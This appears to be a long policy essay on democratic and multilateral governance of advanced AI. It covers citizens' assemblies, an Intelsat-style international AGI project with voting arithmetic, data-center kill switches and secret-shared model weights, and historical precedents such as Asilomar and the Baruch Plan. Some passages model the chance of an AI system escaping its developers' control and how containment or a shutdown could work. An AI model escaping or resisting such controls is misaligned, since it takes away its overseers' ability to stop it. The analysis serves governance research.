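Part of the trouble was that Macron promised something a president could not deliver alone, since parliament could change any bill. For an assembly on AI, the promise should come from the body that will decide. Before the assembly's first session, a parliament could commit to vote on the members' own text within 60 days, before considering any amended version. Legislators could still reject the text, but they would have to do so publicly. Officials and members could also write the legal text together, as they do in the permanent Paris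 assembly. A chapter in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes that assembly's "collaborative drafting process".

### Objections to public deliberation

Whoever organizes an assembly can steer it. In Switzerland, the organizing center also supplied the main expert and part of the funding, and members became more favorable to AI, though this may just be because they learned more about it. Members rated the assembly highly for neutrality, but that is only moderately reassuring because people rarely notice when an argument is missing. Organizers of an assembly on superintelligence could let opposing camps each choose some of the experts, and let members call their own witnesses and change the question. They could also run two assemblies with separately written briefings. If both reached the same conclusion, the briefings probably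 didn't determine it.

Secrecy is a harder problem, since the most relevant facts about a frontier model may be classified or commercially sensitive. An assembly asked in November 2026 about AI and encryption would have known less than the NSA about almost every relevant issue. A few members drawn by lot could get security clearances and tell the rest whether the public briefing was misleading, without revealing why. But clearances take time, and a government that chose whom to clear could exclude its critics. Often the members could work without clearances, using ranges rather than exact figures. They don't need to know how an attack works to decide how long the authorities may keep it secret.

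Another objection is that an assembly in Lausanne or Nairobi has no authority over a company in San Francisco. This is also true of most national parliaments, but a government can make access to its market, public contracts or data centers conditional on rules its citizens have recommended. A small country that tried this alone would probably lose access to the company's models, whereas the EU has enough customers to make a company hesitate to withdraw. For a country with little bargaining power, an assembly may mainly help diplomats decide which alliance to join.

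An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy should pay less attention to small groups chosen by lot and more to enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behavior. The French case gives this some support. Once the 150 members had gone home, they could complain about the bill but had no votes to withhold. Unions, parties and campaign groups last longer and can punish a government that ignores them. An assembly's recommendations would therefore be better protected if such groups had agreed in advance to defend them, though the groups would then want a say in the question the assembly was asked.

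### From commissioning to report

Even supporters such as Chwalisz and colleagues describe assemblies as slow and expensive. The known dates don't all start at the same stage, but they give an idea of the range:

| Assembly | Counting from | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Announcement, April 25, 2019 | Proposals, June 21, 2020 | 423 |
| Snohomish County | Local editorial on the plan, January 31, 2026 | News report on the recommendations, July 7, 2026 | 157 |
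| French-speaking Switzerland | First session, November 1, 2025 | Final report, February 2026 | 92 to 119 |

The French figure includes a pandemic delay, and the law took another 427 days. The Snohomish figure leaves out any planning before The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) appeared, and the Swiss figure leaves out the survey and the lottery.

If AI capability doubled every six months, it would grow by about 80 percent in 157 days and fivefold in 423. A technical threshold that assembly members chose at the start would be badly out of date by the end. Their views on who should hold power would probably stay relevant much longer, which is another reason to ask for those views.

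Very little of this time is spent deliberating. The Swiss members met on four days in a 16-day period, and those in Snohomish spent about 40 hours together, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Recruitment, preparation and writing up take most of the rest. AI can speed up some of that work, such as translation and transcription. But Chwalisz and colleagues warn against letting a model summarize the discussion for the members, because they may then no longer feel that the conclusions are their own.

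A standing assembly would save more time, because its members would already know the subject when a trigger was met. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates, but a similar council could advise on security. During MacAskill's one-month pause, its members could meet on two weekends and report by day 20, leaving the negotiators ten days to use the result. Replacing half of the members each year would ensure that some always had experience. But companies and foreign governments would know for two years which 100 people to lobby, so the council would need strict rules on gifts and contacts, and perhaps anonymity until it reported.

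## Multilateral projects to build AGI

The mechanisms described so far would influence AI that somebody else owns. In a multilateral project, several governments would jointly own the most advanced AI and run it through a board. The board would make choices that a frontrunner now makes alone, such as when to train a larger model, who gets it first and what goals it should pursue.

Suppose researchers at a leading company want to let a new model design its own successor. At present, the company's executives can approve this alone. In a joint project, the researchers would need the board's consent, and delegates from nine countries could ask for more tests or refuse. Governments would therefore learn of the plan in time to stop it.

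But a board has this power only over its own project. If private companies could still train equally capable models, a project with a cautious board would fall behind. Several proposals therefore pair a joint project with a ban on rivals. Founding such a project means choosing centralized security, and governments would at least make that choice openly. But once rival labs had lost their researchers and chips to the project, returning to many independent developers would be slow and expensive. If the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, its voting rules matter far more than those of an ordinary international body.

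### How Intelsat worked

People who propose a joint AGI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a less familiar precedent, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built the first global network of communications satellites. The technology was both profitable and strategically important.

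In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. He soon committed the country to a moon landing and a global satellite system. AT&T, the telephone company, was already planning its own satellite network, but officials expected that network to serve only developed countries, and they wanted to reach developing countries too, partly to keep them from becoming communist. In August 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees on its 15-member board, to set up the global system with other nations.

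The United States negotiated interim terms with a small group made up of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they signed in August 1964. Comsat managed the satellites under a committee of the members. Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States just over 60 percent of the votes, and the terms guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined.

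Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

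Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had secured its favorable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Talks on definitive terms opened in February 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, took management away from Comsat after a transition, and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. They also made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. Those systems and fiber-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War weakened American interest in the organization. It became a private company in 2001.

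Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control and later accept less of it, but weaker evidence that a country would do so with AGI. People in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence it would probably have lost anyway. A country close to AGI might expect its lead to grow. Armed forces could also build separate satellite systems for their secret communications, whereas a single AGI could do both civilian and military work, such as planning deliveries for a company and an army.

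In another respect, allies are in a stronger position now. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realized they lacked the technology. Today the United States depends on the Netherlands for chip-making machines and on Taiwan for chips. Allies could therefore demand better terms, although the talks might take longer than the two years Intelsat needed.

### Intelsat for AGI

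In January 2026, MacAskill turned this precedent into a detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He tentatively favors such a project but expects many of its details to be wrong, and mainly wants a good version ready if political opinion suddenly shifts.

The plan has nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan is just as essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Both China and Taiwan could join later, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

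The other eight founders would ideally form a coalition before approaching the United States, since they could bargain harder together. European countries did the same in the Intelsat talks. Members would pay into the project and receive equity, meaning ownership shares that entitle them to part of the profits:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
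| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not clearly specified |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has neither trained a very large model without permission nor attacked a member. It could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the 10 percent of equity. The project would divide half of that equally among countries and half in proportion to population. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get about 1 percent of the equity. New Zealand, a founder with about 5 million people, would get almost 2 percent if the smaller founders split their 15 percent equally. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

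Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project only if the project approved it and could check that the model would not be able to automate much AI research. That limit is ten times the threshold in California's SB 53, so most commercial AI would continue as before. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

One or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the technical work under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. To make AI safer, MacAskill wants the project to be so far ahead that it can stop for months at dangerous moments without losing its lead. Its developers could use AI researchers to work on safety during the pause.

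The gamble succeeds only if the board uses its lead to slow down. If members disagreed about the danger, or China kept up, the project would have brought AGI closer and gained little time in return. Cost is also a serious obstacle. MacAskill estimates that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without the project, and doubts that governments could easily invest that much, let alone $10 trillion.

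### Counting the votes

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could pass or block any ordinary decision on its own.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could veto these decisions too, but it would need the support of five other founders to pass them, and any four founders could block them. Major decisions include which company builds the AGI, what limits to put on its written constitution, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

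The founders together hold 67 percent of the equity, just above the two-thirds they need. If the smaller founders had equal shares and one of them dissented, the remaining eight founders would have 65.1 percent and would need a later member's support. This would seem to give later members real influence.

However, this assumes that every share carries a vote. Shares that companies buy do not, and the 10 percent for countries in good standing may not either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Removing those shares from the count makes the American share of the votes larger:

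| Shares without votes | Total voting equity | US share of votes | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| The 23% for later investors, if companies buy it all | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

With 52 percent of the equity, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes on its own once 22 percent of the equity carried no votes (52/78). MacAskill proposes selling the 23 percent in stages, so if unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with at least 67.5 percent of the votes.

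The requirement for six founders to agree would then be the only check on the United States in major decisions. The main plan includes it, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This looks like an oversight, but if governments signed that text and companies bought nearly all of the 23 percent, the United States could rewrite the AGI's constitution, release its weights and amend the treaty on its own.

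Negotiators could avoid the problem by copying Intelsat, which required a fixed number of points from members other than the United States. Company shares would not affect such a rule.

They should also look closely at which decisions count as ordinary. The list of major decisions omits starting and pausing a training run. A two-thirds vote would set a general policy on when development must slow down, but if that policy were vague, the United States could decide alone how fast to go. Since the main reason for having the project is to have time to slow down, the list should include the start of each large training run.

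### How many leaders would have to agree

MacAskill and Hadshar use a very simple model to explain why sharing control should make autocracy less likely. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance, at any given time, of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk is 20 percent if one leader controls the project, but if *n* leaders would have to cooperate and their motives are independent, it falls to 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 percent for four leaders.

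The number *n* depends on the project's rules, and can be much smaller than the number of members. It is six for a major decision that needs six founders, and one for an ordinary decision, which the US administration can make alone. If American soldiers could seize the data centers and run the models, *n* would be one for every decision, whatever the treaty said.

Leaders' motives are also unlikely to be independent of one another. A war or depression could make voters in several countries want a strong ruler at the same time, and political movements spread across borders. If every leader relied on the same AI for advice, that could add to the problem.

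To see how much this matters, suppose the world is in a crisis a quarter of the time. Each leader has a 50 percent chance of seeking autocracy during a crisis and a 10 percent chance otherwise. The average is still 20 percent (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1), but the chance that several leaders seek it together rises sharply:

| Leaders who must cooperate | Independent motives | Motives linked by crises |
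|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 0.39% |

With four leaders the danger is about ten times greater than in the simple model, and with six it is about 60 times. The danger is still far below 20 percent, so sharing control remains worthwhile. But adding more countries that would panic at the same moment helps less than the simple model predicts. It would be better to choose founders whose politics differ, or to give some votes to institutions that outlast governments, such as constitutional courts.

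The model also leaves out pressure from the United States. Some founders depend on US military protection, and a prime minister who does not want autocracy might still give in to keep it.

### Guarding against an American takeover

MacAskill's plan supplements voting with shared control over the computing hardware. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the United States tried to take over the project after building AGI, the others could shut the data centers down.

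Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, concedes that the United States might not accept this. In a milder variant, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. That would probably be easier to sign but much less useful, because the United States would still have the half on its own soil if the other founders destroyed theirs.

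As with the switches proposed for American and Chinese data centers, a country might use its switch in an unrelated dispute or by mistake. If each of the nine founders had a 1 percent chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one did would be about 8.6 percent a year. Requiring any three founders to act together would make such incidents rarer while still letting the allies stop an American takeover.

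The plan would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six would have to act together to unlock them. One suitable method is Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number, then randomly choose a degree-five polynomial whose value at zero is that number. Each founder would receive one point on the polynomial's curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and find the number, but five points are consistent with every possible number and so reveal nothing about it.

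This would protect weights in storage better than weights in use. To run a model, a data center normally has to decrypt the weights, and a government that seized the building at that moment might be able to copy them. Specialized chips could make copying harder, but the founders would need to be confident in those chips before AGI existed. Washington might worry instead about the other founders, since six of those eight could unlock the weights without it.

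### Companies, China and the rest of the world

A project that contracts out its work needs companies willing to do it. The company that won the contract would get far more computing power than it could afford alone, but its rivals would lose the right to train frontier models. MacAskill would let companies buy shares in the project, partly to win their support, and thinks some of the best researchers would rather work for an international project than for one government.

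If the companies refused, the United States might be able to force them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defense. The president might also use it to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act gives the president that much power without the approval of Congress or the courts. Even if it does, a company's best engineers could still resign.

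China would be harder to persuade. It could buy shares as a later member, but the United States would have a permanent majority. If China declined and kept training frontier models, it would lose its AI-related trade. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem to be racing toward superintelligence, but might start if it believes the United States is. An American-controlled project with ten times the usual computing power could easily lead China to believe this.

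The project could even provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues think war between nuclear powers over AI is hard to imagine at present, but more plausible if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. To reduce this danger, MacAskill proposes that the project share profits with countries in good standing and promise never to use AI to violate their sovereignty. The profits give China a reason to cooperate, but the promise is much less reassuring because China would have no kill switch or piece of the weights to enforce it with.

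Most other countries would also have little say. The nine founders have about 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill accepts that this is unfair, but thinks it may be the best arrangement the United States would agree to.

MacAskill and Hadshar add a more contentious argument. They want the people in charge to hold diverse moral views, and point out that going from one ruler to 100 million citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

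This is a decent argument for preferring nine democracies to one autocrat, but a poor one for excluding everyone else, because people need votes to protect their interests as well as to contribute their moral views. The board's moral diversity would be little comfort to Indians if the project released a system that ruined their country's software industry. The founders could partly address this without giving up their majority, for example by letting a large group of countries in good standing delay a deployment for 60 days.

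### A single laboratory

Other proposals would place AGI development in an international laboratory with much less freedom to build. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, possibly in a neutral location such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet, and the facility would share its benefits with all signatory countries.

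The consortium would ban outside training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit 1,000 times lower than MacAskill's and the same as the one in MIRI's draft agreement. Its scientists would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They could build something slightly more capable only after that succeeded. If they could not prove that a system was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

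Miotti and Wasil (2023) would give the consortium more powers in *Taking control*. It would set the worldwide limits on computing power and maintain a system for quickly halting dangerous training or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would practice with regular drills, for instance by working with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of Britain's AI summit in November 2023, but no such treaty followed.

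The proposal omits the rules that MacAskill spells out. Researchers and world leaders would need convincing evidence before allowing a more powerful system, but neither paper explains how the leaders would vote or who would settle their disagreements with the researchers. If every country had one vote, a majority of small countries could overrule the United States and China, which would then have little reason to join. Weighted votes would bring back the problem of a dominant member. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether any of this is politically feasible.

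A single facility is easier to guard than several, but it is also a single point of failure. Suppose each advanced AI developer independently has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its systems. If one escape would be fatal for everyone, three developers create about a 14 percent chance of disaster, so a single facility is much safer. If the other developers could contain an escape, disaster would require all three to fail, which has about a 0.01 percent chance. A single facility would still have a 5 percent chance of disaster, because no other developer could contain an escape. A monopoly, like centralized security in general, is therefore safer only if defenses are weak.

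Hausenloy and colleagues recognize a related problem, that a monopoly could slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches. They suggest instead a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would preserve some variety, but every laboratory would still answer to the same governments, and a slow or badly run bureaucracy would hold all of them back.

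Miotti and Wasil call their consortium a "CERN for AI", but people also use that phrase for a shared laboratory without a ban on competitors. CERN's member governments pay for accelerators that no country wanted to build alone, and each has one vote on its council. A similar AI laboratory could give scientists from many countries the equipment to study advanced models and test companies' safety claims. Its council would decide what the laboratory studied and published, but the frontrunners would still make the most important choices about AGI. This may be an advantage for a government that prefers pluralistic security.

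### Spreading shares in private companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes widening the ownership of AI without founding an intergovernmental project. In his proposal, Open Global Investment, one or more private companies would develop AGI under safety rules set by their own government, and individuals and governments around the world could buy shares in them.

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) compares the idea with the alternatives, based partly on Bostrom's opinions and partly on Algon's own. Algon estimates that it would take months to set up, because company law and stock markets already exist, while a new Intelsat or CERN would take years. The companies would also resist it less. The version with several companies is similar to the present situation.

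The company's directors would decide what to build and sell, its shareholders would elect the directors, and the host government could block a dangerous product. A foreign government that bought 5 percent of the shares would receive 5 percent of the profits paid to shareholders, but might have much less influence. In one illustration of the model, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000 votes each. If the special class made up 1 percent of the shares, its owners would have 91 percent of the votes, so the same few people could keep running the company while its profits spread around the world.

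Influence would also depend on wealth. Bostrom replies that a project owned by the American government would exclude everyone outside the United States, whereas foreigners could at least buy shares in a company. That is a fair point against nationalization, but people with no savings would still be excluded unless their government or pension fund invested for them.

Critics also doubt that investors could rely on their property rights. A government that sees AGI as vital to its security might seize the company, and foreign shareholders could do little about it. Bostrom points to the high demand for American bonds as a sign that investors still trust the United States to honor its commitments. Repaying a bond is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up control of superintelligence, so this evidence is not very strong.

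Another critic, Wei Dai, objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger to humanity. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish people financially for responding to the incentives they faced, but accepts that the plan is compatible with higher taxes on their gains.

The main models give the key decisions to quite different people:

| Model | Who decides when to release a model | Who may build a rival |
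|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and at least five other founders | Nobody above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval |
| MAGIC | Member governments and scientists, under rules still to be written | Nobody above 10²⁴ operations |
| CERN-style laboratory without a ban | Member governments for the laboratory's models, companies for their own | Anyone whose government allows it |
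| Open Global Investment | The company's directors, subject to the host government | Anyone, unless the host government backs a single company |

Open Global Investment is the easiest of these to reverse, and the version with several companies preserves pluralistic security. But it gives people outside the host country the least power to stop anything. Bostrom intends it as a temporary arrangement until humanity works out something better for superintelligence.

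### Interim terms and how they end

MacAskill's plan is also meant to be temporary. The draft treaty requires members to agree on definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The reasoning is that nobody can design a good government for a world with superintelligence in advance, and that people will do better after a few years of thought and with AI's help.

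Intelsat's experience suggests the timetable would be tight. Four years passed between the first conference on its definitive terms and their entry into force. If an AGI project needed as long, talks would have to start within a year of AGI. An expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI if this was in doubt, but the draft doesn't explain who would appoint the committee. A member that benefited from the interim terms could try to fill it with people who would delay the announcement.

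More seriously, the draft doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. The old terms would presumably continue, as Intelsat's did during its talks. Since the United States could veto any amendment, it would have little reason to accept a smaller share. After five years with superintelligence, the United States might also no longer need the other members.

The treaty could instead reduce the American share automatically. Unless the members agreed otherwise, the share might fall from 52 percent of the votes to 40 percent, the cap Intelsat adopted in 1973. If the whole reduction came on one day, an American president might be tempted to seize the project the day before. Equal yearly steps over five years would be safer. The first step would end the automatic American majority by lowering the share to 49.6 percent. The share would have to be measured as a percentage of all votes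 cast, because otherwise shares without votes could restore the majority. The reduction would also have to start while the other founders' kill switches still worked.

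## Earlier technologies and the timing of collective decisions

Intelsat's members signed their interim terms eight months before launching their first satellite, when none of them had a commercial network to protect. Genetic engineering, embryo research, the United Nations Charter and atomic energy are four other cases that show how much timing can matter. Atomic energy has two rows in the table because American officials decided how to use the bomb before governments began to discuss controlling it.

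| Case | Warning | Convening | Decision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | February 24, 1975 | February 27, 1975 | June 1976 |
| Embryo research in Britain | First IVF birth, July 1978 | 1982 | Report in 1984, act of Parliament in 1990 | 1991 |
| UN Charter | Outbreak of war, September 1939 | August 1944 (four powers), April 1945 (fifty nations) | June 26, 1945 | October 24, 1945 |
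| Use of the atomic bomb | June 11, 1945 | May 9, 1945 | May 31, confirmed June 21, 1945 | August 6, 1945 |
| International control of atomic energy | May 1944 | January 1946 | Blocked, December 1946 | None |

### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could assess them. Leading researchers agreed to wait, although nobody could force them to.

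The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the press. Most of the scientists were doing or planning recombinant DNA research. The organizers did not seek official government delegates.

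Small groups of experts had written working papers in advance. The organizers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and on the last day the participants debated each section and voted on changes by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume if every experiment had adequate containment. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

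In June 1976, 23 months after the call for a moratorium, the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines based on these principles. Researchers who broke the guidelines could lose their federal grants, but private companies did not have to follow them.

The conference had a session on ethics and law but focused on how to do the research safely. It did not settle whether society should want genetic engineering, who should own the results, or what armies might do with them. Inf'OGM, a French organization critical of genetically modified crops, objects that no social scientists or philosophers attended and that the organizers deliberately kept to technical risks. It also calls the conference closed, which is an overstatement, since 21 journalists attended. The participants did not discuss how anyone would check compliance, so Berg and colleagues attached an outline of a monitoring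 system to their report afterwards.

Asilomar's narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since biologists could settle containment in four days but had no special claim to decide who should own a living organism. The conference came early enough to shape laboratory safety, but courts and investors decided most of the questions it left out. Genentech, one of the first companies to commercialize the technique, opened 11 weeks before the guidelines came out, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent modified bacteria.

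### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, was born in Britain in July 1978. The technique also left spare embryos that researchers could study. In 1982 the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and embryo research. Warnock (2017) recalls that the committee's task included advising whether to permit IVF at all, a much wider question than the scientists at Asilomar considered.

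Some people wanted a complete ban on embryo research, while others hoped it would improve fertility treatment. In 1984 the committee proposed a compromise under which researchers could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for up to 14 days. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, which is the first sign of the body's head-to-tail axis. An American advisory board had already suggested the same limit in 1979.

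Parliament took another six years to act. In 1985 a bill that would have banned most embryo research won its first major vote by a large majority, but its supporters ran out of parliamentary time. Researchers meanwhile followed a voluntary licensing system. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo past 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that came earlier. A new regulator began issuing licenses in 1991.

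This was slow, but the default had not become entrenched, because nobody could yet do what the law prohibited. *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos*, a commentary from the Progress Educational Trust, notes that embryos had survived in the laboratory for at most five or six days. The limit therefore placed no practical constraint on researchers for decades. It was also easy to apply, since an inspector needed only to know when fertilization took place. The Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day limit should be extended to 28 days* reports the common criticism that the number was an arbitrary compromise. Some arbitrariness was probably useful, though, because people who disagreed about an embryo's moral status could still agree on its age.

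Pressure to change the 14-day limit on embryo research grew once it began to constrain researchers. In 2016 scientists kept human embryos alive almost to the limit, and the British regulator, the HFEA, has since recommended extending it. The limit was easier to keep between 1990 and 2016, when researchers had little to gain by exceeding it, and it is unclear whether it can last now that they have more to gain.

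### Six years of drafting and two months in San Francisco

The UN Charter was a much larger undertaking than either of these rules, but fifty nations finished it in two months because a few governments had already written most of it.

van der Merwe and Hadshar trace this work in a rough research note for Forethought. Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning a new international organization in 1939. The work stalled, then resumed in early 1942 with a subcommittee that met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943 the American draft contained an assembly of all nations, a court, a secretariat, and a small council to handle security, where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China would each have a veto. The four powers agreed on the outline at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944.

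According to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*, 850 delegates met from April 25 to June 26, 1945, and passed every part of the UN Charter by a two-thirds majority. The Office of the Historian's *Introductory note by the Editor* dates the start of substantive work to May 7, after the four sponsoring powers had agreed on their own amendments. The delegates therefore had 50 days for that work. The Charter took effect on October 24, once the five permanent members of the Security Council (the four sponsors and France) and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it.

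Early drafting also gave American leaders time to win support at home. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War, so President Franklin Roosevelt involved senior Republicans in the planning, and the State Department sent out more than 1.25 million copies of the Dumbarton Oaks text. The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43 percent in December 1944 to 60 percent three months later.

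The countries that had not written the draft could improve it at San Francisco but not change who held power. They widened the range of subjects the General Assembly could discuss and, with strong support from Australia, obtained a broader rule against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. Campaign groups helped get human rights and education into the text. But the smaller nations failed to restrict the veto, as the University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* describes, and the sponsors could veto any amendment to the draft.

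The Charter did allow for a conference to review it after ten years. That was a weak concession, because all five permanent members would have to accept any amendment. Governments planned the conference for 1955 but never held it. The only amendments so far, between 1965 and 1973, made room for the growing number of members.

Almost all the delegates in San Francisco were also unaware of the atomic bomb. While they were negotiating, a secret committee in Washington was discussing how to use it, and the United States tested it 20 days after they signed the Charter. The delegates gave five governments a veto over international security without being able to consider the weapon that would soon dominate it.

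### The atomic decisions of 1945

A few people had tried to start that discussion earlier. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the physicist Niels Bohr met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Bohr urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling atomic energy before an arms race started. Neither did. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

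In early May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise President Harry Truman on using the atomic bomb and on postwar policy. Its members were senior officials and science administrators, and a panel of four leading physicists advised them. The Nuclear Museum suggests that Stimson's side created the panel partly to appease other scientists who objected to military use of the bomb.

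On May 31 one of the four physicists, Ernest Lawrence, suggested demonstrating the bomb to Japan first. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the committee rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. It instead recommended using the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

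Eleven days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a secret objection. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the weapon in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the Allied nations. The scientists argued that if the United States used such a weapon by surprise, other countries would hardly trust it when it later proposed a ban. They predicted that an arms race would begin by the morning after the first use, and that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

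The committee's scientific panel disagreed, and on June 21 the committee confirmed its recommendation. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6, 56 days after the Franck Report.

This was not a collective decision, although the people who made it had real authority and knew that they had alternatives. Congress and the Allied governments had no seat on the committee, and nobody represented the people of the target cities. Even the scientists who built the bomb got their objections to the committee only after it had decided.

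### Why international control failed

After Hiroshima, governments tried to decide together how to control atomic energy. The UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the US State Department appointed a five-member board of consultants to prepare a plan. The board worked on little else, could visit the secret atomic plants, and finished its plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), in 52 days. Its members began with very different views but agreed on the essentials after a month.

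The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous facility itself, rather than rely mainly on inspectors watching national programs. Countries could keep safer work such as medical research. Any dangerous plant outside the authority would then be evidence of cheating, without anyone having to prove what its owner intended. The authority would spread its facilities across several countries so that none would gain too much if the system collapsed.

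Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate at the UN, presented a revised version on June 14. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for guaranteed punishment of violators, with no veto to protect them. Baruch thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the whole system was working.

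Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out how to verify the ban. The veto would remain. At the end of December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so they never took effect.

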